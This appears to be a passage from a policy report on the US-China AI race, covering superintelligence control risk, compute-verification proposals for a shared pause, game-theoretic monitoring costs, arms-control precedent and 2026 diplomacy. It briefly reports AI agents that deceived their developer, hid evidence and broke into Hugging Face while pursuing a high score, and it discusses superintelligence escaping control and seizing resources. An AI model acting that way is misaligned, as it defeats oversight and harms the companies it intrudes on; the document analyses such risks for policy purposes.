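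Democracies have advantages because voters can remove a government, courts can block its actions, and companies can refuse its requests. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and have gradually dropped those bans since 2024. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike in the American campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use hadn't crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

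Powerful AI could also weaken the checks that make a democracy safer. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictator's robot soldiers would never join a coup, and an elected leader's might likewise never refuse an illegal order. Preferring that a democracy build it first is still reasonable because a democracy starts with more ways to correct a bad leader, but those protections would need to survive the technology.

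### If nobody can control superintelligence

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it.

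Their argument starts with how developers train AI. Developers adjust a model's parameters until it behaves well in training, rather than writing aims into it, and many different aims could produce that behaviour. Evolution similarly shaped humans to have children, yet humans invented contraception. A superintelligence whose aims differed from its makers' would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering, and it would be clever enough to succeed. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but they couldn't learn by trial and error, because the first real test of their methods would come with a system strong enough to defeat them.

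Senior researchers at the leading labs accept part of this. In September 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means making an AI's aims match what its developers intend.) Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

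But "not yet" is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares make. An optimist can reply that training already makes models behave well most of the time, and that each generation of AI could help researchers control the next. The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for each side. The agents deceived their developer and hid the evidence, which fits the book's argument. But they seem to have been trying to get a high score, which is close to what OpenAI trained them to do, and people were able to stop them. The central disagreement is whether methods that work on systems people can still stop will also work on systems they can't.

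Some invented numbers illustrate how much the builder's nationality matters. A system that stays under control is worth 100 if it is Western and 40 if it is Chinese, and one that escapes control is worth nothing. If the West keeps control with probability *w* and China with probability *c*, a Western system is worth 100*w* − 40*c* more than a Chinese one on average. This difference is the sum of 100(*w* − *c*), the benefit of better control, and 60*c*, the benefit of better use.

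| How hard control is | West keeps control | China keeps control | Benefit of better control | Benefit of better use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5% | 3% | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Possible with great care | 60% | 30% | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Easy | 98% | 95% | 3 | 57 | 60 |

The builder's nationality hardly matters if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. If control is easy, nationality matters a lot, but almost entirely because governments would use the system differently. Greater Western skill makes a large difference only if control is possible but takes great care. A race would leave less time for that care. If hurrying cut the West's chance of keeping control from 60% to 30%, its whole advantage in control would disappear. If the chance fell to 12%, the rushed Western system would be worth no more than the Chinese one.

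## Whether a shared limit could be checked and would last

A limit that also bound China would remove much of the pressure on Western developers to hurry, but neither Washington nor Beijing would accept one without a way to tell whether the other was cheating. Inspectors could probably detect very large secret training runs today, because most advanced chips come from a few factories and sit in large data centres. Research would be harder to check, and a pause would become harder to police the longer it lasted.

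### What inspectors would check

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what governments would need in order to police a limit. Barnett works at MIRI and bases the analysis on the institute's draft treaty.

Inspectors would start with the factories. A handful of plants make nearly all the best AI chips, and those plants depend on a few suppliers of memory and chip-printing machines. Inspectors could compare the number of chips that left the factories with the number that owners declared. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be much easier than finding those already sold.

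China's smuggled chips, which make up about a third of its compute, would be especially hard to count because smugglers avoid leaving records. If China hid just 1.5% of the compute it had at the end of 2025, it would have the equivalent of 30,000 H100s hidden. Working together, these could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about two months.

A data centre that size would be hard to hide, though. Satellites can photograph new buildings and cooling equipment, and power lines show where large amounts of electricity go. Barnett also wants new chips to work only while they report their location.

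Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing, since most proposals let companies keep serving customers. Heavy traffic between chips suggests training, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a few chips can answer a customer's question on their own. This clue is less reliable for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

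According to Barnett, monitoring devices still have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and be able to withstand attacks by governments. Until then, inspectors could ask to see everything that runs on the chips. As a last resort, owners could switch the chips off while a rival's inspectors watched. That would be easy to check, but the owners would lose their customers.

Inspectors could check research by keeping track of leading AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that refused inspections, and interviews can't prove that an army has no classified programme. Interviews would also reveal less as AI systems did more of the research.

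### What would make checking impossible

Barnett asks what could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, even if they all later wanted to. The paper also rates how hard each development would be to reverse:

| Development | Why it matters | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to many owners and hidden sites | Inspectors can't find enough of them | With difficulty |
| More countries make advanced chips | Inspectors have more factories to watch | With difficulty |
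| Labs learn to train models across many small sites | Large data centres are no longer necessary | With difficulty |
| Training becomes much more efficient | A few chips can produce a dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Copies may survive anywhere | Almost impossible |
| A major power refuses inspections | Its rivals won't accept limits either | Yes |

Efficiency may improve faster than the threefold a year that MIRI's draft assumes. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. At that rate, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in a little over one year instead of four, bringing banned models within reach of a small office much sooner.

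A finished model is even harder to control. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train one, but a few chips can run it. The parameters can fit on a laptop's disk, and labs save many copies during training. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Barnett therefore wants to stop dangerous training runs rather than rely on controlling models afterwards. The paper's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could automate enough AI research to produce a more dangerous successor. The leading labs may therefore build a model that meets the definition before any model could cause a catastrophe directly.

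Nobody knows in advance which model would be too dangerous or how many lost chips would be too many, so Barnett recommends acting early. That reasoning could justify drastic measures at almost any time, but the measures Barnett recommends are fairly modest. Governments would track chips, pay for better monitoring devices, require labs to report dangerous capabilities, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

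The recommendation to restrict exports of chip-making machines could eventually make a shared limit harder to check. The restrictions keep chip production concentrated for now, but if they spur China to build its own industry, American inspectors will be able to count China's chips only if Beijing lets them into its factories.

### How much monitoring both sides would pay for

In the second half of *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out when two rival governments would voluntarily keep to a pause. Monitoring has to be good enough that neither expects to gain by cheating, but cheap enough that both prefer paying for it to racing.

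The game is another prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while its rival pauses gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. But if the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

If the rival has a probability *p* of finding out in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Pausing is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than pausing once *p* reaches 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it would miss most attempts.

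The amount of monitoring needed depends on how long the rival has to respond. If inspectors uncover a secret programme at a rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32% chance requires *mw* to be 0.383, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

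At the start of the pause, a leader has 12 months to respond, because that is how long the follower needs to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips. A secret programme that begins later has more compute and catches up sooner, although neither country's official models have improved:

| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Remaining gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
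| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain from a shared limit falls to zero at month 18.9, when the leader has 6.9 months to respond. After that, inspections could still be thorough enough to deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for them.

Gan also calculates how changes to the example would move that date:

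| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

Safety research makes the pause more valuable, so governments have less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. In the example with monitoring at half the cost, cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8, because a government that started cheating then couldn't catch up before the 36-month pause was due to end.

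The dates are illustrations, since Gan had no data for setting the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. Governments might also want much better than a 32% chance of catching a cheater, because at that level a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time. A 90% chance of catching it within 12 months would take six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth.

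Greater danger doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to keep. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan raises this to 80%, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but cooperation can last only until month 10.4. With a 28% risk, pausing is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. Racing also remains a possible outcome if the two governments distrust each other.

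However, the example may overstate what the follower could gain by cheating, because it treats any overtaking as decisive. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still reach the most advanced level first because it has more compute. The short deadline therefore matters mainly if even a temporary lead would let the follower do serious harm.

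### Whether a five-year pause could hold

Plan A's pause, from 2035 to 2040, would last 60 months, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Plan A would also bring the two countries roughly level, which makes cooperation look even harder to sustain, because a country that cheated would move ahead immediately. If it needed a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation could last only 12.4 months, and if it needed only six months, cooperation would never start.

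But the cheat in that example secretly uses its country's normal research programme. Under Plan A, inspectors would have traced about 98.5% of all chips, so a cheat would have to use the other 1.5%. If it used them all for capability research, it would have 3% of the usual research compute. In Gan's model, speed grows with the square root of compute, so the secret programme would run at 17% of full speed. In the case with a 12-month decisive lead, cooperation would then last about 43 months instead of 12.4.

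That is still short of 60 months, because the calculation assumes the hidden stock doubles every six months, as the declared stock does. If inspectors kept every new chip out of the hidden stock, the secret programme would need more than eight years to gain the same lead. A five-year pause could then last, provided the programme didn't also find much more efficient methods. Most of the benefit comes from stopping new chips from being diverted, which is also the easier part of the inspectors' job.

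### The arms-control record

Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first in 1991, despite deep mutual distrust. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, each country had already stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

This took decades. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on inspections. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and still allowed underground tests. An AI agreement might similarly start by limiting huge training runs and leave research for later.

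Inspectors have also missed undeclared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a large secret programme elsewhere. Even the Montreal Protocol, a ban on ozone-damaging chemicals with almost universal support, has been violated. In 2018 scientists reported rising emissions of a banned gas, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Air samples revealed that violation, but software leaves no comparable trace in the air, so inspectors would have to rely on tracking chips, buildings and electricity use.

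Arms control has been rare. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think one reason is that, in Gan's summary, the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns where a data centre is, how it is powered and who guards it also learns how to sabotage it. Access to training records could reveal valuable methods, and some chips may be in military data centres that an army would not want a rival to see.

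Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources, not this danger. If governments gave the exposure as much weight as the cost of inspections, the total cost would double and the agreement in the main example would never start. Devices that confirm a single fact, such as whether a group of chips is training a large model, could therefore be worth much more than the money they save.

Agreements also end. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. But both countries had relied on inspections for most of the treaty's life, so an agreement can be useful even if it doesn't last.

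### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not agreed on any limits that would need inspection. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump then hosted Xi in Washington, where they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also planned an agreement on how their armed forces would communicate in a crisis, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

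The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI. A more serious gap was that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The reporting channel could still be useful. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a prompt explanation might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a government attack.

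On 26 September, the day after the summit, Trump ruled out slowing down or working with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He repeated his refusal three days later, after meeting the heads of American AI companies (Gillund, *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*, 2026). Inspections would require the opening up that he rejected. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

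On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is unclear whether the talks took place before the end of the month.

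Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Outsiders would struggle to check whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. The agreement also places no limit on developing AI.

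In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead and that China was ordering few H200 chips as it tried to build its own. If that continues, more of China's chips will come from factories that only Beijing can open to inspectors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Russia's absence

Russia is not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing. That need not prevent an agreement, since neither government fears that Russia will reach the frontier first. But a long halt would make Russia more important. Computing power equivalent to 10,000 H100s is far too little to compete with American labs, but it could exceed the training ceiling in MIRI's draft in about three days.

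Better training methods would add to the danger. With today's methods, Russia would need a training run of nearly four years to match Grok 4. If efficiency tripled every year, a run started three years from now would need less than two months. The countries in the agreement could slow this improvement by banning the research, but Russian researchers could continue, and others might move to Russia to join them.

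Barnett thinks members could use diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force to deal with a few countries that refused to comply. Since Russia has nuclear weapons, members would mainly have to deny it chips. China could do most to help, because Russian companies already build on Chinese models and could rent Chinese data centres. The United States and China could probably begin an agreement without Russia's signature, but it would last for years only if China stopped supplying Russia with the means to break the limit.
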